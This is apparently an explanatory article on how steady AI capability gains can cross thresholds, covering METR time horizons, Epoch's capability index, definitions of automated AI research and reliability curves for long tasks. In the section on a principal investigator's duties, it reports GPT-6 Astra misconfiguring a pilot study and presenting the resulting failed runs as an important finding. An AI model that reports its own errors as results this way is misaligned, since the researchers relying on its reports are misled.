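# Thresholds and tipping points in AI capability: how steady progress can suddenly change what AI is used for

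## What thresholds and tipping points are, and how AI progress is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can improve steadily while the way people use them barely changes for years and then shifts within months. Researchers who plot the skill of successive systems against time mostly get smooth curves. A capability threshold is a level at which a small further gain changes the best way to use a system. Much of the disagreement about how suddenly AI will alter a profession is about whether such thresholds exist and how near they are.

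In programming, steady improvement in AI led to a sudden change in how people used it. For about three years after ChatGPT's release in 2022, people mostly worked with AI by prompting it back and forth. According to Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, late in 2025 they began to hand hours' worth of work to agents (AI systems that carry a job through many steps alone) and get usable results back in minutes. The models behind the change were improved versions of earlier ones, with no visible break in method. Early in 2026, a three-person team at StrongDM, a security software company, even forbade humans to write or review its code, though people still drew up the product plans and looked over the finished product. But Mollick also observed that remarkably little had changed in most organisations.

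### Discontinuities, thresholds and tipping points

People call all sorts of sudden changes tipping points, and the loose usage hides differences that a forecaster needs.

A discontinuity is a jump in the trend of some measure of AI capability, where a new model scores well above the level that earlier models gave reason to expect. A change in the trend's slope is not a discontinuity. For example, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best score on the group's own capability index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

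AI capability can cross a threshold without a jump in the trend. Suppose a laboratory can give a data analysis to an AI system that gets it right four times in ten. Finding and redoing the failures takes longer than doing the work by hand, so the scientists do it by hand. Some months later, the system gets it right six times in ten. Using it and fixing its failures is now faster than working by hand, so it makes sense for the laboratory to switch, even though the system has improved only somewhat.

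A tipping point is a threshold past which change keeps itself going, whereas further change after an ordinary threshold depends on an outside push. If no further money, chips or researchers went into AI, the laboratory in the example would keep its new routine and nothing more would follow. But if AI systems were by then doing enough of the research that produces better AI systems, improvement would continue anyway. Global Tipping Points' *Key concepts* (2023), which comes from research on climate and society, similarly defines a tipping point as a threshold beyond which change in part of a system becomes self-perpetuating. This definition allows for tipping points that are slow, and for some that people can reverse.

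The most exact treatment comes from two social scientists. Lamberson and Page (2012), in *Tipping Points*, defined a tipping point as a discontinuity between the current and the future state of a system. In symbols, let *x* be the state today and *F*(*x*) the state to which it leads after some time *T*. Ordinarily a nudge to *x* gives a nudge to *F*(*x*). At a tipping point *x*\* the future jumps:

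$$\lim_{x \uparrow x^*} F(x) \neq \lim_{x \downarrow x^*} F(x)$$

Social systems are uncertain, so *F*(*x*) is normally a spread of probabilities over possible futures, and Lamberson and Page proposed measuring a tip by how much that spread changes. One candidate is the fall in entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. If two ways of working are equally likely to prevail in a field, the entropy is one bit. If some event then makes one of them 95% likely, the entropy drops to about 0.29 bits. But entropy is the same, 0.47 bits, before and after a swing from 90–10 in favour of one outcome to 90–10 in favour of the other, so it is also useful to measure divergence, the distance between the spreads before and after.

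Lamberson and Page also sorted tips by what jumps. In a direct tip, gradual change in a variable leads to a jump in that same variable. For example, a few more laboratories adopt a tool, and soon nearly all have it. In a contextual tip, gradual change in one variable leads to a jump in another. Ecologists use "tipping point" in two similar ways, as van Nes and colleagues (2016) pointed out. Some mean the critical level of an outside condition, such as the flow of nutrients into a lake, at which the lake shifts to another state. Others mean a point of unstable balance, like a ball on the crest of a hill. The AI puzzle is mainly contextual, because capability rises gradually while use jumps. Lamberson and Page's definition also covers simple thresholds, because it requires a jump in the future state but doesn't require the change to sustain itself.

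Exponential growth on its own fails even this wide test. If a quantity doubles every *d* months, then

$$F(x) = x \cdot 2^{T/d}$$

and a start 1% higher today means a finish 1% higher later, wherever one starts. No value of *x* is special. Such growth still catches people out. Bacteria that double every hour stay invisible in their dish for a day or two and then cover it within hours, in an example from *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, the companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence. But the colony did nothing new at the moment somebody noticed it.

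The nuclear example does contain a tipping point. In a lump of uranium, each neutron produces, on average, *k* further neutrons. Adding uranium raises *k* smoothly from just below one to just above it. The system tips when *k* passes one, and exponential growth follows. After *n* rounds, the number of neutrons has been multiplied by *kⁿ*. With *k* at 0.99, a thousand rounds leave about four neutrons in every 100,000; with *k* at 1.01, they multiply the number about 21,000 times. For any fixed number of rounds, the outcome still varies smoothly with *k*, and a true break appears only as the rounds continue without end. Real tipping points are therefore steep changes rather than true breaks.

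### Time horizon

To say that a threshold is near, one needs a measure of capability. The best known comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it. They timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks, ran AI systems on the same tasks, and fitted to each system an S-shaped curve that relates its chance of success *p* to the human time *t*:

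$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The time horizon *h* is the task length *t* at which a model's chance of success is one half, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's model o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

Progress has since sped up. Faisal reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows from one hour to 40 hours in 19 months, compared with 37 months at the old rate. Faisal's figures come from an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). METR added far longer tasks for this update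 because it regarded any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with the earlier set.

A time horizon of 40 hours refers to tasks that take people 40 hours, not to how long a system can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At a 50% horizon, success averages 50% across tasks of that length, but the odds vary from task to task. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

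A larger limitation is that METR's standard tasks cover a narrow range of work, mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a computer can check. The people whose times set the human baseline were new to the tasks, as a new hire would be, and someone who already knew the project would often be much faster. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

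For its November update, METR also tested models on work that calls for judgement. It asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is how developers train them. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, works well where a program can check the answer and poorly where success is ill-defined or slow to show, as in choosing a research direction.

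The absolute numbers are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, carried the uncertainty in how long people took on the tasks through to the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. But a systematic error as large as the spread between the people METR timed could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate is therefore more reliable for forecasting than the estimate that the best models have a time horizon of one working week.

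### The capability index

Epoch AI takes another route. Benchmarks, the standard tests of the field, wear out: once every good model scores near 100%, a test no longer separates them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) stitches nearly 40 benchmarks into one score, as the group explained in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The statistical model behind it gives each AI model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and estimates all of them together so that the expected score is

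$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

On Epoch AI's index, a model ranks high if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixed the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 154, with an uncertainty range of about 152 to 158, but that score is now a year old. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If that relation still held, the best models of late 2026, whose time horizon is around a working week, or about four doublings beyond GPT-5's, would score near 170. This conversion is rough and can't replace a measured score.

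The index is broader than the time horizon and harder to interpret. A score of 154 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. A model that excels in one specialty may get a low score. Developers can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which inflates the result, and Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, do this more than others. Because the index is built entirely from scored tests, it is of little help in judging whether a model can decide which problem is worth a year's work.

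On a graph, the time horizon climbs exponentially while the index follows something closer to a straight line. The difference is mostly one of units, though newcomers sometimes take it for a disagreement. The logarithm of *h* in the time-horizon curve corresponds to *C* in the index, and the logarithm of the task's length corresponds to *D*, so steady steps in *C* match steady doublings of *h*. Both series also bent upward in 2024, though estimates of the bend in time horizon vary. Epoch AI put it at 40%, while the essay *METR Time Horizons* compared a doubling time of seven months before the bend with about three and a half months after.

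An exponential fit METR's data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots to infinity, but this doesn't establish that capability itself grows exponentially. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps in the way that degrees Celsius do, so words like "exponential" describe the measure as much as the capability. This objection seems right, but changing the scale cannot alter the order in which models improved or the date on which a laboratory found it worthwhile to hand a job to AI.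 It can make progress appear to jump, so it is worth checking the measure before accepting that a jump is real.

### Two expectations, and the case of the principal investigator

People who look at the same smooth curves disagree about how suddenly AI's practical effects will arrive. Those who expect sudden change point to human brains, which are three or four times larger than those of chimpanzees and built on much the same plan, and to engines, which improved for two centuries before they displaced most American horses in about twenty years. The If Anyone Builds It website adds that a single missing ability, perhaps long-term memory, could hold a system back until somebody supplies it, but concedes that nobody knows where such thresholds lie. Others expect bottlenecks and slow adoption to spread the change over many years. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared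 the horizons inferred from ECI scores with those that OpenAI and Google reported for work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Much of that gap is to be expected, given METR's own warnings about tidy tasks. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026. That finding is harder to discount, though it covers only a few months at one company.

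Scientific research tests both expectations. In the familiar arrangement, a person is the principal investigator, who chooses the research questions, assigns the work and judges the results, and AI is a research assistant. The disputed shift would make an AI system the principal investigator, with other AI systems working under it. Several levels of automation lie between the two roles. A principal investigator's work also depends heavily on the judgement that METR's models lacked in November 2026, so a long time horizon on software tasks cannot settle the dispute over this shift.

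A forecaster has to get from the curves to a claim about that role, and the steps have an order:

1. Define the shift closely enough that two observers of the same laboratory would agree on whether it had happened.
2. Convert the trend in skill into the chance that a system finishes a whole job, and check that any jump is not a product of the measure.
3. Find the success rate at which handing over the job costs less than doing it by hand.
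4. Work out how far the steps that people still do hold back the total.
5. Test whether AI-run research speeds up AI progress enough to sustain itself.
6. Estimate how long people and organisations take to follow.
7. Weigh the result against what AI systems have so far done in research, and only then set a date, along with the observations that would move it.

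## Defining the shift so that it can be judged

Well-informed observers can disagree about how far AI has taken over a company's research. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has an early warning threshold for the automation of its research and development (R&D). After seeing extensive internal data, the evaluator METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible readings, and that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. A useful definition should therefore rest, as far as possible, on what outsiders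 can check.

The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra pointed out in *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026) that someone who expects powerful AI within a few years can double or triple their median forecast just by changing what counts as powerful AI.

### Five choices

"AI now runs research" could refer to one university laboratory, a company or a whole field, so a definition has to specify whose work it covers. Cotra's definition of full automation covers the work of the technical staff at whichever AI company is in the lead. She treats AI research separately from AI production, which includes chip factories and power plants and involves far more physical work.

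The next choice is which tasks count. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists over sixty tasks in six categories. It is modelled on O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations that describes research work too vaguely to show what AI has taken over. Epoch AI split a task in two whenever AI seemed likely to master its parts at very different times.

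The definition should also include the share of the work that AI must do. A percentage can mislead because AI changes what work a company takes on, as a reader commented on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Suppose a laboratory's staff carry out the same 100 analyses a month as before, while AI agents add 300 routine ones that nobody would otherwise have done. AI now does 75% of the analyses without having replaced anyone.

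One must also decide whether to measure what AI can do or what people use it for. Chan and colleagues proposed tests and controlled trials to measure capability, and headcount, how researchers spend their time and AI's role in high-stakes decisions as evidence of use. Staff surveys are easier to run but less reliable. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that a survey in it provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the sample size, the framing and coarseness of the questions, and the difficulty people have in giving calibrated answers.

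Epoch AI judged AI by the standards it sets for its own staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the criteria on average. This still counted as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of their work if a person had submitted it. Epoch had dropped the simple task of making a basic chart from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. It is easier to check whether work meets an existing standard, or whether people have stopped doing it themselves, than to check a general impression of how much AI helps.

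Finally, a definition needs a baseline. The essay *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* proposes rating AI by how many times faster a company's employees would have to work to match its usefulness in making more powerful AI. The rating assumes that the company has had about six months to adapt and spends as much on running AI as on salaries. The baseline is employees who have only the AI publicly available in January 2023. If they had current AI and simply deferred to it, the rating would compare the AI with itself.

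A reader raised a problem with that baseline in the comments. Developers now use AI to generate training data and grade answers, and the current way of training models might not work at all without it. By the essay's definition, even fairly old models might then count as a huge acceleration. The author replied by limiting the definition to work that employees would typically do. The reader answered that the narrower definition could miss an AI that is mediocre at employees' usual tasks but extremely good at mass-producing practice tasks for training other AI.

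A claim that AI speeds up labour is also weaker than a claim that it speeds up progress, because research needs computing power as well. The essay's rough guess is that AI as useful as having employees work three times as fast would make overall AI progress only about 1.6 times as fast.

### Rating tasks by automation level

Epoch AI rates each task on its list from 0 to 5. Anthropic has adopted the scale and labels the ratings AL0 to AL5, as 吕 reported in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

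- **AL0:** AI adds nothing.
- **AL1:** AI is occasionally handy, for instance for looking things up, but the same people do the work in the same way.
- **AL2:** AI assists. It speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person does most of the steering and reviews everything.
- **AL3:** AI collaborates. It does large pieces under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together.
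- **AL4:** AI leads. It completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output.
- **AL5:** AI works alone, with little or no human involvement.

Anthropic's example of AL4 is a data pipeline that breaks overnight. An engineer gives Claude the error report and tells it to fix the problem. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, reruns the pipeline, compares the results and writes an explanation.

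The scale lets observers argue about one task at a time, which is easier than arguing about research as a whole. But Epoch AI describes its ratings as quite subjective, and Anthropic says the same about the line between AL3 and AL4. Ratings also depend on how broadly the task is defined. The pipeline repair is AL4 if it is the whole task. If the task is to keep the company's training data in good order for a year, the repair is one part of a job that people direct, which is closer to AL3. Observers therefore need to share a task list as well as a scale. Even a shared list can go out of date, because AI systems may not need to do some of the tasks that people do, such as writing memos to summarise results for colleagues.

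### Removing the humans

Cotra imagines removing all the people from a field of work and estimates how far output would fall, which avoids the need for a task list. In farming the answer has always been 100%, because tractors and harvesters would stand idle. Removing the machines instead would probably cut yields by well over 90%. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other.

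To state her milestones in symbols, let *P* be the pace of progress when people and AI work together, *A* the pace with AI alone and *H* the pace with people alone.

- **Adequacy** is the first point at which AI alone makes any progress at all: *A* > 0.
- **Parity** is the first point at which removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people: *P* − *H* > *P* − *A*, which simplifies to *A* > *H*. People may still be better at many important tasks.
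- **Supremacy** is the first point at which removing the people would raise productivity: *A* > *P*. Chess is already there. A person who defers to the computer on every move can still draw, but adds only cost.

Cotra earlier defined full automation as the point where removing the technical staff would cause a slowdown of less than 25%, which corresponds to *A* > 0.75*P*. She calls the 25% fairly arbitrary and places this point somewhat beyond parity. Parity probably does come first, but the algebra doesn't guarantee it. If AI alone could manage 80% of the joint pace and people alone 90%, a company would pass the 25% test without having reached parity.

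People may not notice when adequacy is reached. In April 2026 Cotra thought that AI research hadn't reached it, and that if agents were left to themselves, they would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she wasn't sure, because tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might still push the field forward a little over some years.

To find out whether AI agents could do the research alone, a company would have to stop its researchers from working and wait. If the agents could keep up only 2% of the normal pace, the company would lose 98% of its progress to learn that the figure was above zero, while its competitors carried on. No company would do this, so nobody would observe that AI had become barely adequate to do the work alone. Handing over everything makes sense only much later, when AI alone does nearly as well as researchers and AI together. Records of actual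 use will therefore lag well behind the point at which AI becomes adequate.

A company could run a smaller trial, such as leaving agents alone with one project for a month. This would be informative, but it could miss problems that take longer to build up, and the agents would still draw on code, data and plans that people left them.

### The superhuman AI researcher

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, uses a milestone called the superhuman AI researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as roughly the point at which a company would rather replace all its human researchers with AI than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. If *H*\* is this team's pace, the condition is approximately *A* > *H*\*.

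This milestone is more demanding than parity, which compares AI with the people a company actually employs. It is less demanding than the group's other main milestone, AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, since a superb research system might still be poor at law or graphic design. Because the imaginary team has no AI, better AI tools don't raise the standard. But no company will ever face this choice, so an observer has to estimate *H*\*, and two observers could easily differ by enough to change the verdict.

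### One laboratory, several verdicts

In a hypothetical laboratory, AI leads 30% of the tasks (AL4) and does none alone (AL5). On a scale where the laboratory's current pace of progress is 100, AI alone would reach 40, the laboratory's own staff without AI 30, and the world's best researchers without AI 60.

| Definition | Condition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI leads at least a quarter of tasks | 30% ≥ 25% | Passed |
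| Adequacy | 40 > 0 | Passed |
| Parity | 40 > 30 | Passed |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 40 > 60 | Failed |
| Full automation, by Cotra's 25% test | 40 > 75 | Failed |
| Supremacy | 40 > 100 | Failed |

One could truthfully say both that AI matters more to this laboratory than its staff do and that the laboratory would make 60% less progress without its staff.

Real companies are harder to place because nobody knows these numbers. 吕 reports that AI led 26% of Anthropic's R&D work in August 2026 and did none of it alone, so the company would meet the definition in the table's top row but almost certainly fail the test of the superhuman AI researcher. According to a summary by the science communication group Globaia, METR found that the company's speedup came mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important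 parts of model training.

### What a principal investigator does

None of these definitions settles whether AI has become the principal investigator. That role consists of six duties: choosing the question, planning the work, assigning it, judging the results, stopping dead ends and answering for the outcome. The top two automation levels would look like this for each of them:

| Duty | AI leads (AL4) | AI works alone (AL5) |
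|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | AI ranks possible questions within a broad aim, and a person approves one | AI picks the question and work begins |
| Planning | AI writes the plan and budget, and a person approves them | AI sets the plan and spends the money |
| Assigning work | AI divides the work among agents, and a person can change the assignments | AI decides who does what, including any people |
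| Judging results | AI assesses the findings, and a person checks before anyone relies on them | The AI's assessment stands |
| Stopping dead ends | AI recommends ending a project, and a person decides | AI ends the project and moves its resources |
| Answering for the outcome | A person answers | A person or institution still answers, unless law and custom change |

A laboratory could reach AL4 on every coding and analysis task and still have a human principal investigator. At AL4 a person makes the request, corrects the course and approves the output, which amounts to the investigator's duties of choosing the question, stopping dead ends and judging results. Who is in charge depends on the level AI has reached on those duties, so the share of all tasks at AL4 is a poor guide.

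Those duties also call for different skills. In Epoch AI's trial, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. While running a pilot study, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An AI that made this mistake as principal investigator might have spent the next month's budget following up the supposed finding.

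Answering for the outcome depends on what funders, journals and courts accept, more than on what AI can do. It is best to leave it out of a test of capability and track it separately. With that duty set aside, a claim that two observers could check might read:

> In at least half of the projects that laboratory L began in the first half of 2027, AI systems chose the question, planned and assigned the work, judged the results and decided when to stop. People overruled fewer than one in twenty of those decisions. Reviewers who did not know which projects AI had run rated the results of those projects at least as highly as the results of the projects that people ran.

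Observers could check the first two sentences against project records. The blind review is necessary because people may stop overruling AI simply out of inattention. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers may come to instruct agents without supervising them. The figures of one half and one in twenty are as arbitrary as Cotra's 25%, but if both sides agree on them beforehand, neither can change them after seeing the results.

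## Turning rising skill into the chance of finishing a job

Forecasting when AI will meet a definition like the one above requires knowing how often a system of a given skill finishes a given job. Skill can rise for years while the success rate stays near zero, and then a moderate further rise can take the rate most of the way to 100%. The success rate follows an S-shaped curve as skill rises, and a steeper curve means a shorter changeover.

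### Chess ratings

Chess has a long record of machines overtaking a human standard. Players have Elo ratings, which rise and fall with their results against other rated players. The system assumes that every 400 points of rating lead multiplies a player's odds by ten. If *E* is the expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win, and *d* is the lead, then *E*/(1 − *E*) = 10^(*d*/400), and solving for *E* gives

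$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A program rated 500 points below a grandmaster can expect to score 5%, and gaining 50 points raises that to only 7%. The same gain takes a program level with the grandmaster from 50% to 57%. This formula can also be applied to jobs instead of opponents. In the time-horizon curve, the logarithm of the horizon corresponds to the player's rating, and the logarithm of the task's length corresponds to the opponent's.

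*Horses*, an essay by Andy Jones of Anthropic, uses chess and the replacement of horses by engines to argue that steady progress can end human superiority suddenly. Jones wrote that chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year for 40 years, and that a grandmaster who could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 would lose 90% ten years later. At that rate, the reversal would actually take about 15 years, because going from an expected score of 90% to one of 10% means going from a 382-point lead to a 382-point deficit, a change of about 763 points. In ten years, a grandmaster's expected score would fall from about 81% to 19%.

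Jones's dates also look too late for an ordinary grandmaster. Several grandmasters had already lost games to programs by 1989, according to the essay *Just How Good Are Modern Chess Computers?*, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. Deep Blue was a purpose-built supercomputer, but in 2002 and 2003 commercial programs drew matches with Vladimir Kramnik and Garry Kasparov, the two highest-rated players in the world. In 2005 the chess machine Hydra scored five and a half points out of six against Michael Adams, a top-ten player.

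Suppose programs reached a rating of 2,800 in about 2002 and had been gaining 50 points a year. They would have matched a grandmaster rated 2,500 in about 1996. That grandmaster's expected score against them would have fallen from 90% in about 1988 to 10% in about 2004, which fits the reports that grandmasters had lost games to programs by 1989.

Jones's broader point holds, because the underlying progress was steady. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the best program's rating never jumped by more than ten years' worth of earlier progress between 1984 and 2018, though it noted a jump worth four years in 2008. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimated that programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman play. A given grandmaster's reversal from winning to losing against programs took less than a third of that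 time.

### Jobs with many steps

Many jobs consist of a long series of steps, and one uncorrected mistake can spoil the result. If a system gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it gets *n* steps right with probability *pⁿ*. The number of steps it can complete with probability *s* is therefore

$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An AI system that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing a job of 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of finishing a job of 693 steps, ten times as long. Yet this improvement adds less than one percentage point to a score on single steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that short tests can therefore make progress look slower than it is. For a job of 100 steps, the chance of success rises from 13% at 98% per step to 37% at 99% and 90% at 99.9%.

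It is hard to count the steps in real work, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used time instead. He borrowed the idea of a hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next moment if one has not failed yet. Suppose an AI agent has the same hazard in every minute that a person would need for the task. Its chance of success then halves with each additional time horizon of work, just as a radioactive sample halves with each half-life. For a task of length *T* and a 50% time horizon *H*,

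$$p = 2^{-T/H}$$

An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. High reliability is possible only on much shorter tasks. An agent with a 40-hour horizon would succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about six hours and 99% of the time on tasks of about 35 minutes.

To find how long a changeover takes, hold the job fixed and let the horizon grow. Success reaches 10% when *H* is 0.30 times *T*, and 90% when *H* is 6.6 times *T*. The horizon has to grow by a factor of

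$$\frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln 0.9} \approx 21.9$$

which is about 4.5 doublings. This takes 18 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 31 months if it doubles every seven. At the latest measured rate of 3.6 months, it takes 16.

If a laboratory tried AI on the same kind of job every six months, and the horizon doubled every four months, it would see success rates of about 10%, 44%, 75% and 90%. That rise is fast enough to upset a three-year plan, but anyone who kept testing would see it coming. Later gains also take longer. Going from 10% to 50% takes 1.7 doublings, going from 50% to 90% takes 2.7, and going from 90% to 99% takes another 3.4.

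Suppose a software job takes a person 160 hours, or about a month. An agent with a 40-hour horizon would finish it about 6% of the time. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, the success rate would reach 90% after about 17 months. These figures apply only to tidy jobs like the ones in METR's tests, and they assume a constant hazard.

### Whether the hazard is constant

The constant-hazard curve is simpler than the logistic curve and fits METR's early data roughly as well. It predicts that the 80% success horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. The curve fits human results less well. People succeeded at about half of 90-minute tasks, so a constant hazard would put their success rate on 12-hour tasks below 1%, but the actual rate was above 20%.

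In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull, which has a shape parameter *k*:

$$p = 2^{-(T/H)^k}$$

With *k* = 1, the hazard is constant. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. A lower *k* flattens the curve, so the changeover takes more doublings (4.5 divided by *k*). If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, METR's logistic curve gives a number of doublings between those for *k* = 1 and *k* = 0.6.

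| Curve | Doublings from 10% to 90% success | Time at 4 months per doubling | Time at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (*k* = 1) | 4.5 | 18 months | 31 months |
| Logistic | 6.3 | 25 months | 44 months |
| Weibull with *k* = 0.6 | 7.4 | 30 months | 52 months |

The data don't show whether the logistic or the Weibull curve is right. The logistic fits slightly better, but Ord leans towards the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data. The two curves nearly agree at middling success rates, but the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as the logistic's. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, including very short ones. A forecast of when AI will be 99% reliable at some job therefore depends heavily on the choice of curve.

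All these figures also assume that the curve keeps its shape as models improve. It did in the original data, with the 50% and 80% horizons doubling every 212 and 213 days. But in the comments on *METR Time Horizons*, readers noted that after o3 the 80% horizon seemed to have fallen back to a slower trend, while the 50% horizon had not clearly slowed. One suggested that measurement noise had inflated the recent 50% figures. If the 80% horizon really is growing more slowly than the 50% horizon, high reliability will arrive later than the table implies.

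### What happens during a long task

Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves with a *k* below 1 cannot show that an agent becomes safer as it works and will probably finish once it has survived the first hour. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Agents tend to fail early on the hard ones, so most of the attempts still going later are on easy tasks. Failures therefore become rarer over time even if the hazard in each individual task is constant or rising.

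Controlled experiments suggest that steps often get harder as a job goes on. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. At each turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes.

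Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors it contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Larger models did better with a long but correct history, but were just as prone to follow earlier mistakes with new ones.

Models that reason at length before answering did not have this weakness, and they could do far more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions each model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without step-by-step reasoning, even very large models managed no more than six. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If errors were independent, Claude would make one error in about 1,900 steps and GPT-5 one in about 9,800, so both would score above 99.9% on a test of single steps.

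A simple program could do these sums perfectly, so the experiment is useful for studying errors in long execution but is weak evidence of how well an agent with tools would do. The models tested also date from 2025.

Zhao tested more directly whether a step gets harder when it belongs to a longer job. Qwen3-8B had to work through a chain of small calculations in which each result fed into the next. It completed a 24-step job correctly in 697 of 800 runs, but got the same 24 steps right in only 573 of 800 runs when they were the first half of a 48-step job. For a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the same comparison between jobs of 48 and 96 steps showed a drop of 31.5 percentage points. The largest single cause was the longer list of numbers in the prompt. Measuring an agent's accuracy on short pieces of a project and multiplying the results will therefore probably overestimate its chance of finishing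 the whole project.

### Crashing waves or a rising tide

The strongest evidence for a slow changeover comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a large study of ordinary office work by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) of the research group MIT FutureTech. The study contrasts two ways automation might arrive. If success falls steeply with task length, each improvement takes AI from near-certain failure to near-certain success on a narrow band of tasks, like a crashing wave. If success barely falls with task length, it rises slowly on tasks of every length at once, like a tide.

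The researchers took 6,648 tasks from O\*NET, the database of American occupations, and wrote 12,078 examples of them. They gave each example to five of 41 AI models released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with experience in the occupation then rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A rating of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits.

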